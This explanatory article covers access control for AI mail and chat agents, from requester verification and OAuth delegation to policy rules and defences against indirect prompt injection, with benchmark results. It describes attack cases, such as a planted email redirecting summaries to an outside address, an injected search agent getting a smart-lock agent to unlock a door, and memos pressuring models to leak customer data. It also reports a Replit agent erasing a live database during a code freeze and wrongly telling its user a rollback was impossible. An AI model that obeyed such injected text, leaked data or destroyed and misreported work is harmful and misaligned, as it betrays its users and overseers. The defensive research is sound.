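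A session proves that someone signed in earlier, but not that the same person is making the request now. Emily may have left her laptop unlocked, or an attacker may have stolen the data that keeps her signed in. For a risky request, the company can ask for new proof of identity.

A passkey is one way to verify who made a request. The user's device or password manager holds a private key, and the server holds the matching public key. The server sends a random challenge, the user unlocks the private key with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and the device signs the challenge. The browser ties the passkey to the genuine site's domain, so a lookalike site can't collect a signature that works on the real one.

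Biometric Update recommends a passkey tap, or a biometric check that tests for a live person, when a signed-in session isn't enough. The agent should be unable to produce this proof itself, and the same applies when a human has to approve an action. An agent could produce the passkey proof if it controlled a password manager that could use the passkey without the user's involvement.

### How identity is lost between agent and tool

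Even after a user signs in successfully, their identity may not reach the system that holds the data. Suppose Dan signs in to the company chat and asks for the customer export. The chat application verifies his identity, but the model writes a tool call that contains only the report name, the week and the file format. A separate program handles the call and opens the CRM with its own credential. The CRM receives a valid request from the agent's account, so it can't apply Dan's access rights or record his name in its log.

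The software that verified Dan therefore has to attach his identity to the call, in a form the model can't change.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines a standard way to do this. OAuth lets a program access a service with a token, a limited credential used instead of the user's password. For Dan's request, the agent's software would send two tokens to a security token service, one representing Dan and one representing the agent. The security token service would check them and issue a new token for the CRM.

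The new token can work in two ways. With impersonation, it identifies only Dan, so the CRM can't distinguish the agent's actions from his own. With delegation, it identifies Dan as the user and names the agent acting for him in a field called "act". The CRM can then check and record both identities. For instance, it could let Dan export a file by hand but refuse the same export when the agent attempts it. According to Biometric Update, the standard doesn't specify what a user may delegate. The company has to decide that, and the receiving system has to enforce it.

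Standards for longer chains of agents are less settled. If Dan's mail agent passes work to a research agent, which then calls a third program, the final token may need to record all of them. McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards supply the building blocks but no consistent way to represent these relationships across different kinds of token. Token Exchange allows one "act" field inside another, but Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) say in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that it lacks common rules for preserving and validating the chain through successive exchanges. Both documents propose solutions but are still drafts. A company with one agent and one CRM can manage without them, but companies that connect their agents to each other's still have to agree on the details themselves.

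Token Exchange also needs an existing token, and an ordinary email doesn't contain one. Even if Dan's message passes DMARC and matches the directory, the agent has no token from Dan to exchange. It can act on its own authority, which recreates the confused deputy problem, or ask Dan to sign in before it retrieves anything sensitive.

### A study of 6,137 tool servers

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside software. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents, carries out their calls and often holds the credentials for the services those tools use. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examines whether these servers check who is calling.

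The researchers collected the code of 6,137 servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. Their analysis program found where tool calls enter each server's code. It then followed the possible paths from there to sensitive operations, such as running commands, reading files or contacting other services, and looked for authorization checks along the way. If the code contained a check whose effect was unclear, the researchers ran the server in their own test environment and observed whether calls succeeded without a new authorization.

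They classed 2,846 servers, or 46.4%, as insecure because authorization was missing, cached or reused across calls. In a manual evaluation of 100 sampled projects, the program missed 7.7% of authorization checks in Python code and 9.9% in JavaScript and TypeScript code, with false positive rates below 5%. These errors are too small to change the overall finding.

The paper's totals are also inconsistent, which is a bigger problem. Its breakdown by category adds up to 3,160 insecure cases out of 5,714, or about 55% rather than 46.4%, and the researchers don't explain the difference. "Roughly half" is therefore a safer summary. Of the 3,160 cases, 1,279 had no authorization check, 242 cached a single authorization, and 1,639 checked while running but relied on stored state or on partial checks that might not cover every call.

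A cached grant can serve every later caller if the server checks only that it holds a valid token. Suppose the head of sales authorises an MCP server to use the CRM, and the server stores the resulting token. When another call arrives, the server finds the token and carries out the call without checking whether the new caller has any connection to the head of sales. The CRM can't detect the mistake, because it receives a genuine token from a server it recognises. The researchers found this pattern in servers for Slack and for Amazon cloud costs, which signed in once with powerful credentials and used them for all subsequent calls.

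Huang and colleagues attribute the problem to the way developers build servers, not to a flaw in MCP. The protocol permits servers to reuse authorization but doesn't specify whose calls that authorization should cover. Developers can't count on a language model to pass along the user's identity, so they often ask the user to authorize the server once and save the result.

The study measures weaknesses in published code, not the number of companies at risk. An attacker must be able to send calls to the server, and a server that runs on one person's computer may accept none from outside. About 85% of the servers came from projects with 50 or fewer GitHub stars, so many may have few users. But popular projects did no better. In a separate preliminary review of 87 MCP-related projects with more than 1,000 stars each, the researchers found eight with authentication flaws that could let attackers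 run commands on the server remotely.

The proposed fix is to create a separate session for each connection and tie the authorization to the program that opened it. This would stop an unknown agent from using a grant made for the company's mail agent. It would not separate Dan's requests from the stranger's, because both reach the server through the mail agent. The server could tell them apart only if each call also carried the verified identity of the person who made the request.

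### Trust levels

A company can turn these kinds of evidence into trust levels and write rules that limit what the agent can do at each level. Each request gets its own level, so Dan may get a low level when he writes from Gmail and a high one when he signs in at work. A scheduled job has no sender when it runs, so its level should depend on who created it and how well that person was verified when they created it.

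| Trust level | Channel and proof | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Unverified | Email without a DMARC pass, or a chat message from an unknown account | Anyone could have sent it |
| 1: Domain verified | Email with a DMARC pass from an address outside the directory | The sender could be a stranger using Dan's name |
| 2: Account recognised | Email with a DMARC pass and an exact directory match, or a chat account the owner has linked to a known person | Someone may have taken over the account |
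| 3: Signed in | Current session through the company's sign-in system | Someone may be using an unlocked device or stolen session |
| 4: Freshly confirmed | Passkey tap, or confirmation of this request through an independent channel on file | The person may have been deceived or may have misread the request |

These levels measure only how sure the company is of the requester's identity. Even a requester verified at level 4 may not be entitled to the data.

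## How are rules written and enforced once the requester is known?

A company can write rules for what its agent may do for each requester, and the policy check applies these rules to each tool call.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose Dan, who works in sales, emails the agent from his work address and asks for this week's customer export. The gateway, a program that receives messages from mail and chat services and starts the agent, handles the email first. The request then goes through six steps:

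1. The gateway reads the DMARC result, finds Dan's address in the staff directory and writes the request context: Dan, email, trust level 2, Tuesday at 9:14.
2. It opens a session and gives the model the text of the email. The request context stays in a separate record that the model can't edit.
3. The model proposes a tool call: export this week's customers as a spreadsheet and send it to dan@acme.example.
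4. The policy check intercepts the call. It takes the requester and trust level from the gateway's record, and the action, data and destination from the call.
5. It compares these facts with the company's rules and answers allow, ask or deny. The call then runs, waits for a person or returns an error to the model.
6. The policy check logs the request context, the call, the answer and the rule behind it.

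The gateway has to write the request context because the model reads whatever the requester sends. If the model filled in the requester's name, a stranger could write "this is Dan, already verified" and the model might copy that into the record. An attacker may still get the model to propose a harmful call in step 3, but the policy check will evaluate the call using the gateway's record.

OpenClaw now has a setting, described in its *tool policy*, that limits the available tools according to who sent the current message. The sender's identity must come from the code that connects to the chat service, never from the message text. An owner can still undermine the setting by writing a rule for a display name, which OpenClaw applies if no rule matches the sender's ID, phone number or username. The researcher who renamed himself "Chris" could have matched such a rule.

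The log shouldn't depend on the model either. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture on approvals for agents, describes a July 2025 incident in which an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database during a code freeze, then wrongly told its user that a rollback was impossible. A user with no other record might have given up on data that could still be restored.

### Eight rules for a small company

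These rules are an example of attribute-based access control. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) defined the term in a guide for NIST, the US standards institute. A system of this kind decides whether to authorise an operation by comparing attributes of the subject, the object, the operation and sometimes the environment with a policy. For the mail agent, the decision can be written as a function:

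D(r, t, a, c, s) → {allow, ask, deny}

Here r is the requester, t the trust level, a the action, c the class of data and s the destination.

Suppose Maya runs a small company and set up its agent. Her rules might look like this:

| Rule | Requester | Lowest trust level | Action | Data | Destination | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone | 0 | Read, reply | Public, such as opening hours | The sender | Allow |
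| 2 | Any employee | 2 | Read, reply | Internal documents | Requester's company account | Allow |
| 3 | Owner or sales staff | 3 | Read | Customer records | Company chat | Allow |
| 4 | Owner or sales staff | 2 | Export | Customer records | Requester's company account | Ask the requester in company chat |
| 5 | Owner or sales staff | 3 | Export, send | Customer records | Outside address | Ask the head of sales |
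| 6 | Anyone | 0 | Read, send | Passwords and keys | Anywhere | Deny |
| 7 | Owner | 4 | Change | The agent's rules | Agent settings | Allow |
| 8 | Any scheduled job | 0 | Export, send | Customer records | Outside address | Deny |

If several rules match, the strictest answer applies. If none matches, the answer is deny.

Maya signs in to the company chat, which puts her at level 3, and asks how many customers renewed this week. Rule 3 allows the agent to look up the number and tell her in the chat. She then asks it to email the customers' names to an outside consultant. Under rule 5, the agent can't send the email until the head of sales approves it. This applies to Maya even though she is the owner, which also limits what someone else could do at her unlocked laptop.

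Dan's email puts him at level 2, too low for rule 3. Rule 4 applies to his export, so the gateway asks him in the company chat whether he requested the file and wants it sent to his work address. If he says yes, the export goes ahead.

The stranger's Gmail message gets only level 1. No rule allows a level 1 requester to have customer records, so the policy check denies the export even though Maya never wrote a rule against it. The stranger can still ask when the office opens. Making his email sound urgent or casual doesn't help him, because tone isn't an input to the function.

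The policy check also has to detect customer data in outgoing messages. If the model pastes customers' names into an ordinary reply, the call may look like harmless text, so the software needs to track what the model has read during the session. The software also needs to check the destination, even in chat, because an OpenClaw agent with the messaging tool can by default send messages across conversations and services. A request in one chat can therefore produce a message in another.

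*A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that simply allowing or refusing a request is often too crude. In its example, a senior manager and a junior analyst ask the same question. The manager gets a detailed financial summary, while the analyst gets an overview without client names or sensitive figures. The paper proposes a separate reasoning engine that would judge the requester's role, relationships and intent, but it reports no experiments. Such an engine could handle cases that Maya didn't foresee, but it would bring back judgements that a persuasive request might influence. She can get part of the benefit more simply by offering one tool that returns customer totals and another that returns names, with a different rule for each.

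### Withholding tools by channel

Maya can make some of these decisions before the model starts by limiting each session's data based on the channel the request came through, as Varonis advises. When the stranger's email arrives, the gateway can open a session without the CRM connector, which the agent uses to reach customer records. The model then has no CRM tool to call, so the policy check doesn't need to block any CRM calls.

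Withholding a tool from the model is easier to get right than checking each call, because the gateway needs only the channel and trust level and doesn't have to interpret the arguments. It may also prevent some of the workarounds that Jha and colleagues saw when agents ran into obstacles, since a model that never had the tool gets no refusal to work around.

But withholding a connector blocks every use of it. Dan's email might justify an export after he confirms it, so either his session must have the connector from the start or a new session with the connector must begin after he confirms. A check on each call can distinguish a customer total from the full list, and a work address from an outside one. Maya can combine the two methods by withholding the connector from sessions at levels 0 and 1 and checking each call in the others. OpenClaw offers a partial equivalent, because an owner can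 run every session except the main one in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own list of permitted tools.

The sessions must stay separate for this to work. If the stranger's email arrives in a session where Maya has already looked up customers, the model can answer from those results without calling the CRM.

The same data may also be available through another tool. Varonis had placed customer exports in Pinchy's mailbox, so removing a CRM connector would not have protected those copies if the agent could still search the mail. A company that withholds the connector must also restrict mailbox search.

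*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to data instead of tools. A permission combines a resource with an action, such as reading the June 2026 calendar. When the agent makes a call, a function supplied by the application determines which permissions the call needs. AC4A subtracts the permissions the agent has and allows the call only if nothing remains. If the agent needs June and July but has only June, AC4A blocks the call. The same permissions apply in a browser, where AC4A covers the forbidden parts of a page before the agent sees them.

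In AC4A's flight-booking demonstration, an agent with permission to read the June calendar could not read July's or add an event in June. It could search for flights but could not book one or read the credit card details until the user granted further permissions. Sharma and Grossman chose these requests to show how the system works, and they don't report attack success rates or how often it wrongly blocked work. AC4A keeps one set of permissions for the agent, so Maya would have to add a way to load a different set for each requester.

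### Scheduled jobs and standing instructions

Suppose Maya adds a rule that lets signed-in sales staff schedule jobs, and Dan schedules a job that posts the number of renewals in the sales chat every Monday. If the gateway ran jobs with all the agent's permissions, anyone who could add a job could use those permissions when it ran. The stranger who was denied the customer export by the policy check on Tuesday could then get it by emailing "send me the customer export every Friday."

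The job should instead run on Dan's authority. When he creates it, the gateway can store his ID, his trust level, the permitted action, data and destination, and an expiry date. At each run, the policy check looks up Dan's current role, so the job stops if he has left sales. *tool security*, an unofficial guide to OpenClaw, describes a stricter arrangement in which scheduling is among the tools the platform removes for everyone except the owner.

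A job that runs at night can't get an immediate answer from a person. UT Austin's lecture recommends that the software prepare the exact action, show it to someone and tie the approval to a digital fingerprint of the contents. In its example, the approval works once and expires after 15 minutes. If the recipients or the file change, the software must prepare a new request. It must never assume approval when the approver is absent. Under these rules, a night job could prepare an email for someone to approve in the morning. Rule 8 is simpler and denies scheduled jobs that would send customer records outside.

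A standing instruction involves two people, the one who gives it and the one who later triggers it. For example, Maya might tell the agent to file every supplier's invoice and send a receipt, and a supplier then triggers the instruction by emailing an invoice. Maya's authority should cover the filing and the receipt, because she specified both. If the invoice also asks for a list of other suppliers, the agent should give that request only the supplier's own level of trust.

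Stored permissions need an end date because people forget about them. In AC4A, permissions last until someone removes them. Sharma and Grossman give the example of a user who lets the agent change one calendar event. The agent could later use the same permission to delete another event on that date. Permissions that expire after one use would reduce this risk, but a weekly job would need a new one every week.

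### Sub-agents

An agent can pass part of a task to another agent, known as a sub-agent. The sub-agent should get no more permissions than the original request allowed, or the main agent could get around a restriction by delegating the work.

AlexClaw's *Agent Authorization Layer* describes how the agent platform gives each skill a signed token that lists its permissions. If the skill calls another skill, the token becomes more restrictive. AlexClaw also refuses call chains more than three levels deep for skills loaded while the system is running. But its core skills skip the policy check, and the recorded context identifies the module that made the call, not the person who asked. The tokens can therefore limit delegation, but they don't give AlexClaw enough information to apply Maya's table.

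In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) show what can happen without such limits. They installed a web search agent with hidden instructions to have the front door unlocked before each search. The search agent couldn't control the lock, so it broadcast a request to the other agents, and a trusted smart-lock agent opened the door.

The SEAgent defence uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy restricts every agent. It records each task as a graph, with arrows showing how information flows between the users, agents, tools and databases involved. People label each tool by its function, its sensitivity and whether its output is private or trustworthy. A rule combines a path through the graph with conditions on the labels. One rule denies any path from an unverified agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity. This rule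 blocks the unlocking call even though the trusted smart-lock agent makes it.

Ji and colleagues report that with four such rules, no attacks succeeded on two standard tests of hidden instructions. On one of these tests, AgentDojo, 39.14% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. The researchers had corrected the labels by hand and written the rules with these kinds of attack in mind, so the result shows how well SEAgent works when the labels and rules are right. They tested the smart-lock attack only as a case study.

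On ordinary tasks, SEAgent raised two false alarms, equal to 5.13% of the tasks that needed three or more tools. Both occurred after the agent used Wikipedia, which the researchers labelled untrustworthy. They suggest labelling it trusted in real use, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so that would also let an attacker's text through. The policy checks took about six milliseconds or less on average, but accuracy was lower with SEAgent's memory system switched on. It averaged 68.29%, compared with 72.97% for an unprotected agent, and fell from 74.39% to 50% on tasks with two tools.

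SEAgent is less suited to deciding what Dan may have. Its graph includes users, but its rules can refer only to agents, tools and databases. One of the four rules blocks email after the agent has read highly sensitive personal data, no matter who made the request. If the customer export were labeled as such data, the rule would block Dan's confirmed request as well as the stranger's. SEAgent keeps different users' histories apart, but Ji and colleagues ran no experiments with malicious users.

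### Should people or a model write the rules?

People can inspect hand-written rules before the agent starts work, but the rules may not do what their authors expect. In OpenClaw, denying the "write" tool doesn't deny "apply_patch", another tool that changes files. An empty entry for a sender in one agent's settings can also override a company-wide restriction on that sender. The documentation explains both behaviours, but an owner could easily miss them.

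General rules also allow more than a particular task needs. For example, an agent allowed to send email doesn't need to send any when its user asks for a summary. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) propose Conseca, in which a model writes a temporary policy for each request. The model receives the user's request and other trusted information, but no web pages or other outside content. Ordinary software then applies the policy to the agent's calls.

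*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy change as the agent learns more. Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy lets the agent search only for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent mail to be sent on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting there. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the model narrows the policy so that the agent can send messages only to that name.

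Progent checks each change with a solver, a program that compares the logical conditions in the old and new policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. If a malicious email causes the model to add permission to forward the inbox, the solver still detects the expansion.

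On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and only 1.0% with it. On a second test, ASB, Progent cut the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. But these runs used GPT-4o, a fairly old model, and approved every expansion automatically, so the figures reflect the model's judgement about which permissions to request more than the solver's guarantee. When a person reviewed the first AgentDojo policy and every expansion, the rate fell to 0%. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer had to check relatively few updates.

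Hand-written rules also reduced the rate on ASB to 0%. The model's policies had failed mainly when malicious tools resembled legitimate ones in name and description. A person who already knew which tools to trust could exclude the others, but the model didn't have that information.

A bigger problem for the mail agent is that Progent assumes the user's request is harmless. If the stranger's email counts as the request, the model may well write a policy that lets the agent send him the export, because the task requires it. A task-specific policy limits the agent to what the requester asked for, so it can't establish whether the requester was entitled to ask.

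Maya therefore needs her own rules that override the model's. Progent supports fixed "generic" policies that take priority over generated ones. If no generic rule matches a call, Progent checks the task's policy, so Maya would have to forbid customer exports explicitly for low trust levels instead of relying on the table's default denial. Progent's rules also cover only tools and their arguments, so the gateway would need to select the right generic policy for each requester. The model could then tighten Maya's limits for each task but not loosen them.

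AC4A can similarly use a model either to suggest permissions for the user to approve or to activate them automatically. Sharma and Grossman call the automatic mode "not secure at all beyond logging". In that mode, the agent could keep retrying a denied action until the model granted permission.

### Missing rules and maintenance

When no rule matches a call, Progent blocks it and SEAgent allows it. AC4A's default depends on the interface. It denies a mapped call unless the agent has permission, but it leaves any part of a web page visible if nobody has linked that part to a resource.

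Blocking is the better default for customer data and passwords. If Maya connects a payroll system and forgets to write a rule for it, employees will complain that the agent can't use it. If the agent allowed requests by default, she might not notice the missing rule until someone had received the payroll data. She can write one broad rule that lets everyone use low-risk tools, such as a public weather service.

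Someone also has to keep the rules up to date. Maya can decide who may export customer records, but she needs an accurate staff directory to know who works in sales. The tool's developer can best describe which data each call reaches. Sharma and Grossman wrote the mapping for Outlook's web calendar without Microsoft's involvement, but a redesign of the page could break it. They consider this maintenance the main practical limitation of AC4A, since a mistake can block legitimate work or expose data.

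Updates can break simpler rules too. OpenClaw's image inspection tool is now named "view_image", and owners with older settings that use "image" need to run a repair command. Automatically written policies still need checking. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) presents a system that generates policies and improves them from feedback, but its developers say they still need a tool to test at scale whether the policies are complete.

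Maya can test her table by replaying the three requests whenever she changes a rule, a model or a connector. She can also check the log for calls that matched no rule. If Dan is repeatedly refused a harmless report, she can add a rule for that report without allowing access to the rest of the CRM.

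## What if a trusted request is altered by untrusted content?

The rules so far judge each tool call by who made the request, so they can allow a call that someone else's words have altered. Suppose Maya has added a ninth rule to her table that lets the owner, at level 3 or above, send a summary of her own mail to any address. She signs in to the company chat and asks the agent to summarise her unread mail and email the summary to Dan. One of the unread messages, from the stranger's Gmail account, says that summaries of this mailbox must also go to records@archive.example. The agent may well send two emails. The gateway records both as requests from Maya at level 3, so the policy check allows both, although she asked for only one.

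This is an indirect prompt injection, so verifying Maya more strictly wouldn't help. The policy check also needs to account for what the agent has read since Maya made the request. It can lower the trust level of the whole session, or treat each argument of a tool call according to where it came from.

### Lowering the session's trust level

The gateway already gives Maya's session a trust level when she makes her request. It can also give a level to everything the agent reads, and keep the session at the lowest level so far:

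tₙ = min(t₀, ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ)

Here t₀ is the requester's level and ℓᵢ is the level of the i-th item the agent reads. Maya's request would then go as follows:

1. The session starts at level 3, because Maya has signed in.
2. The agent reads an email from Dan that passes DMARC and matches the directory. The session falls to level 2.
3. It reads the stranger's email, and the session falls to level 1.
4. It proposes to email the summary to Dan. Rule 9 requires level 3, so the policy check denies the call.
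5. It proposes to email the summary to records@archive.example, and the policy check denies that too.

The policy check stops the attack without recognising it. But it also blocks the email Maya wanted, and would have done so even if the stranger had only asked about opening hours. Most inboxes contain something from an outsider, so a mail agent would spend much of its time at level 1.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this method with two levels, trusted and untrusted. Once the model has read anything untrusted, it can no longer take consequential actions such as sending email. Answering the user counts as harmless under these rules, so Maya would still get her summary in the chat.

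The level can't rise again during the session, because the stranger's text is still in the model's context. Maya can open a new session and ask again, but any notes the agent saved from the old one must keep their low level, or the stranger's instruction could return through them. *APPA* (2026) allows an exception. The owner can register a conversion that gives a piece of data a better label, but only up to a preset limit, so an unreliable classifier can't label arbitrary text as trustworthy.

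The owner can also block fewer actions. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, give this rule for an action a:

Deny(a) ← ExternalSend(a) ∧ Tainted(a) ∧ HasSecret(a)

An action is "tainted" if it depends on untrusted input, directly or through earlier steps, and it "has a secret" if it depends in the same way on sensitive data. The rule denies an action only if it is tainted, has a secret, and sends something outside the company. These three conditions are close to Willison's lethal trifecta. Maya's email to Dan would go through because he is inside the company. But the stranger could still get the agent to do damage internally, such as deleting files, because the rule covers only sending.

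### Labelling each argument

The arguments of a tool call can come from different sources. In the email Maya wants, Dan's address comes from her request and the staff directory, while the text comes from her unread mail. In the email the stranger wants, both the address and the text come from the mail. A provenance label on each argument records its source, so Maya can write a rule that a recipient must come from the requester or the directory, while the text may come from anywhere. The policy check then allows the email to Dan and denies the one the stranger wants.

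The rule must also cover the decision to make the call. If the stranger's email told the agent to send Dan the payroll file, the address would be fine, but Maya never asked the agent to send it. Costa and colleagues therefore suggest requiring both the call and its recipient to come from a trusted context, exempting only the message text.

Conditions make this harder. Suppose Maya asks the agent to email Dan only if a supplier has raised its prices. She chose the action and the recipient, but the supplier's text determines whether the email is sent. *SPA* (2026) passes the condition's label to every step that depends on the condition, so it would reject the email if the rule for sending required trusted inputs.

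The software also has to work out where a value came from after a language model has handled it. It can easily trace an exact copy of an address by searching the request and the tool results for the same characters, but a paraphrase is harder to trace. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) passes a label on whenever one piece of data causally contributed to another, and gives each label a confidence score between 0 and 1. This can follow information through a rewrite, but someone has to decide whether a score of 0.6 is enough to block an email.

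The table compares how the two methods would treat several tasks for Maya, assuming that her inbox contains mail from outsiders.

| Task | Session lowered | Arguments labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise unread mail in the chat | Allowed | Allowed |
| Email the summary to Dan | Blocked | Allowed |
| Email the summary to the stranger's chosen address | Blocked | Blocked |
| Write to the accountant at the new address in her email | Blocked | Blocked, unless Maya names that email as the source |
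| Add a meeting that a supplier proposes | Blocked | Allowed if Maya asked for it and the rules accept details from mail |

Labels on arguments allow more legitimate work, but they still hinder it when the task needs a detail from the email. The accountant may really have a new address, but an attacker who had read about her move could also have written the email.

### Planning without reading the mail

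FIDES, the full system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids some of these blocks by keeping untrusted text away from the planning model, which chooses the tools. When a tool returns an email, FIDES stores the untrusted parts in variables and shows the planning model only the variables' names. The planning model can pass a variable to another tool without seeing its contents. If the task requires reading the text, a second, "quarantined" model with no tools reads it, and FIDES stores the answer in another variable that keeps the untrusted label.

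For Maya's request, the planner would fetch the mail, have the quarantined model summarise it, store the summary in a variable, and email the variable's contents to Dan. The stranger's instruction never reaches the planner, so it can't cause a second email. It could still spoil the summary, for instance by making the quarantined model return an empty one.

A supplier's meeting request is harder to handle because the planner must know whether the supplier has made one. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no and show the planner only that. The sender can then influence the plan through only one bit of information, which is too little to carry an instruction. The quarantined model extracts the date and time into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading.

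CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), separates the two jobs in a similar way. Both systems draw on an idea Willison published in 2023. As Li, Cao and Xiao explain in *ToolFence* (2026), a paper on a competing system, CaMeL's planning model turns the user's request into a short program. A restricted interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and who may read it. A quarantined model handles any untrusted text.

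In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list CaMeL as peer reviewed and FIDES as a preprint. They advise readers to give less weight to conclusions about runtime enforcement than to those about areas where more of the work is peer reviewed.

### How many tasks the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Attackers hide instructions in the data that the tools return. Without policy checks, an ordinary GPT-4o agent carried out 152 of the injected tasks. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against FIDES or the ordinary agent, whose whole session became untrusted.

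The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

| AgentDojo environment | No checks | Session lowered | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Average completion across the four environments fell from about 84% to 42% when the session was lowered and to 50% with FIDES. Travel is the exception because many of its tools are allowed to run in an untrusted session as long as they reveal nothing confidential. FIDES did worse there because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's score on travel rose from 41% to 68%. Both models are now old, so a current one would probably lose fewer tasks to such mistakes.

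A better model can't complete tasks that the rules forbid. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES blocks by design. The right actions depend on what the agent reads in about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, compared with 5% in the office environment. An agent that answers requests by email would be closer to the banking case than the office one, since each email determines what it should do.

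The finding of zero successful attacks also depends on how the researchers labelled the data and counted attacks. They labelled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels fitted the attacks perfectly. A company would have to label its data without knowing where the next attack will come from. They also excluded some attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successes, such as calls that the policy had blocked and Slack messages that it permitted. The result is good evidence that the checks enforce the rules when the labels are correct, but it doesn't show that a company will label its data correctly.

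Palumbo and colleagues compared the two methods more directly by running both as policies in FORGE, their enforcement system. They used AgentDojo's built-in GPT-4o agent, apparently without the variables that FIDES adds, and ran 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks five times under each policy. All the runs below also repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results, itself a simple defence.

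| Policy | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| No consequential calls after untrusted content | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Rules on the origin of each argument | 62.5% | 0.9% |

Both policies stopped nearly all the attacks, but the rules on arguments let the agent complete almost twice as many tasks. When the researchers excluded attacks whose calls FORGE had blocked, the attack success rates fell to 0.3% and 0.2%. The remaining attacks worked through the agent's final answer, which FORGE didn't check. Palumbo and colleagues wrote the argument rules and had a stake in the outcome, but that alone probably doesn't explain a difference of 29 percentage points in task completion with the same agent and tasks. Even the better policy prevented the agent from completing about a fifth of the tasks.

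### ToolFence

ToolFence tries to recover more of those tasks by writing new rules for arguments for each request. As in Conseca, a model drafts a list of permissions from trusted information only, and ordinary software enforces it. Each permission specifies a tool, how often the agent may use it and where its sensitive arguments must come from. The request can set an argument's value or name the source to take it from. The agent can choose the value if nothing important depends on it.

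If Maya asks the agent to pay the amount in "bill-december.txt" to the company named there, ToolFence accepts the account number from that file. If another email supplies a different account number, it denies the payment, even though the tool and the amount are correct. The same mechanism would let Maya write to the accountant's new address if she says which email contains it.

When the agent needs something that isn't on the list, a separate model decides whether to allow it. That model is given the request, the tool and the kind of source each argument would come from, but not the proposed values. If it approves, the agent gets the new permission, and the software still checks the actual values when the agent makes the call.

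Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on AgentDojo and three other benchmarks. ASB, the Agent Security Bench, covers ten kinds of agent, and in this test its attacks came through tool results and poisoned memories. AgentLAB spreads an attack over several records, so the harmful step appears only after several legitimate searches. MCPTox hides instructions in tool descriptions. The results below are for agents running on Qwen3-max. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the second is the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

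| Benchmark | No defence | CaMeL | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 66.3 / 21.2 | 43.1 / 0.0 | 64.3 / 0.0 |
| ASB | 71.5 / 40.2 | 45.3 / 10.4 | 67.2 / 4.2 |
| AgentLAB | 62.4 / 76.3 | 40.1 / 35.2 | 61.1 / 29.4 |
| MCPTox | 67.2 / 38.1 | 44.4 / 12.3 | 65.4 / 6.1 |

These figures can't be compared with those for FIDES or FORGE, because the models, attack wordings and AgentDojo versions differ. In the table, ToolFence lowers the share of tasks completed by one to four percentage points, while CaMeL lowers it by more than twenty. On a sample of 200 AgentDojo runs, CaMeL took 81.7 seconds on average, compared with 10.3 for ToolFence and 6.3 with no defence.

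The comparison comes from ToolFence's developers, who adapted CaMeL to their test. ToolFence had help from GPT-4.1-mini, which drafted and judged its permissions whichever model ran the agent, while CaMeL could use only the agent's model. That help doesn't explain the whole difference, because when GPT-4.1-mini also ran the agent, ToolFence completed 72.3% of the AgentDojo tasks and CaMeL completed 48.4%.

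AgentDojo may also be too easy a test for a mail agent. Li and colleagues found that 524 of its 629 combinations of task and attack required a tool the user's task didn't need. A simple list of permitted tools can block many of those. Only 85 reused the right tool with a changed argument, like the stranger's second email. In AgentLAB, where the attacker builds up a false reason for the harmful step, more than a quarter of the attacks got past ToolFence.

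### When the recipient is right but the data is wrong

Untrusted content can also alter a request by getting the agent to share more information than the task needs. Suppose Maya asks the agent to book a courier for some customer samples, and the courier's web page says that "compliance rules" require the value of each customer's contract. The agent is allowed to read those values, Maya asked for the booking, and the courier is the right recipient, so a check on the recipient's address would find nothing wrong.

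Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, tested this kind of attack on two DeepSeek and three Claude models. Each model had to fill in a tool call for a product offer, and its context included an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation. In most sessions, a memo claimed with increasing pressure that the offer needed these details. In 90 of the 120 sessions, the model also had an instruction to withhold or minimise the data, but in 40 of those 90 it still copied at least one protected detail into the call. The strictest instruction reduced this to 8 of 30 sessions, all with Claude models.

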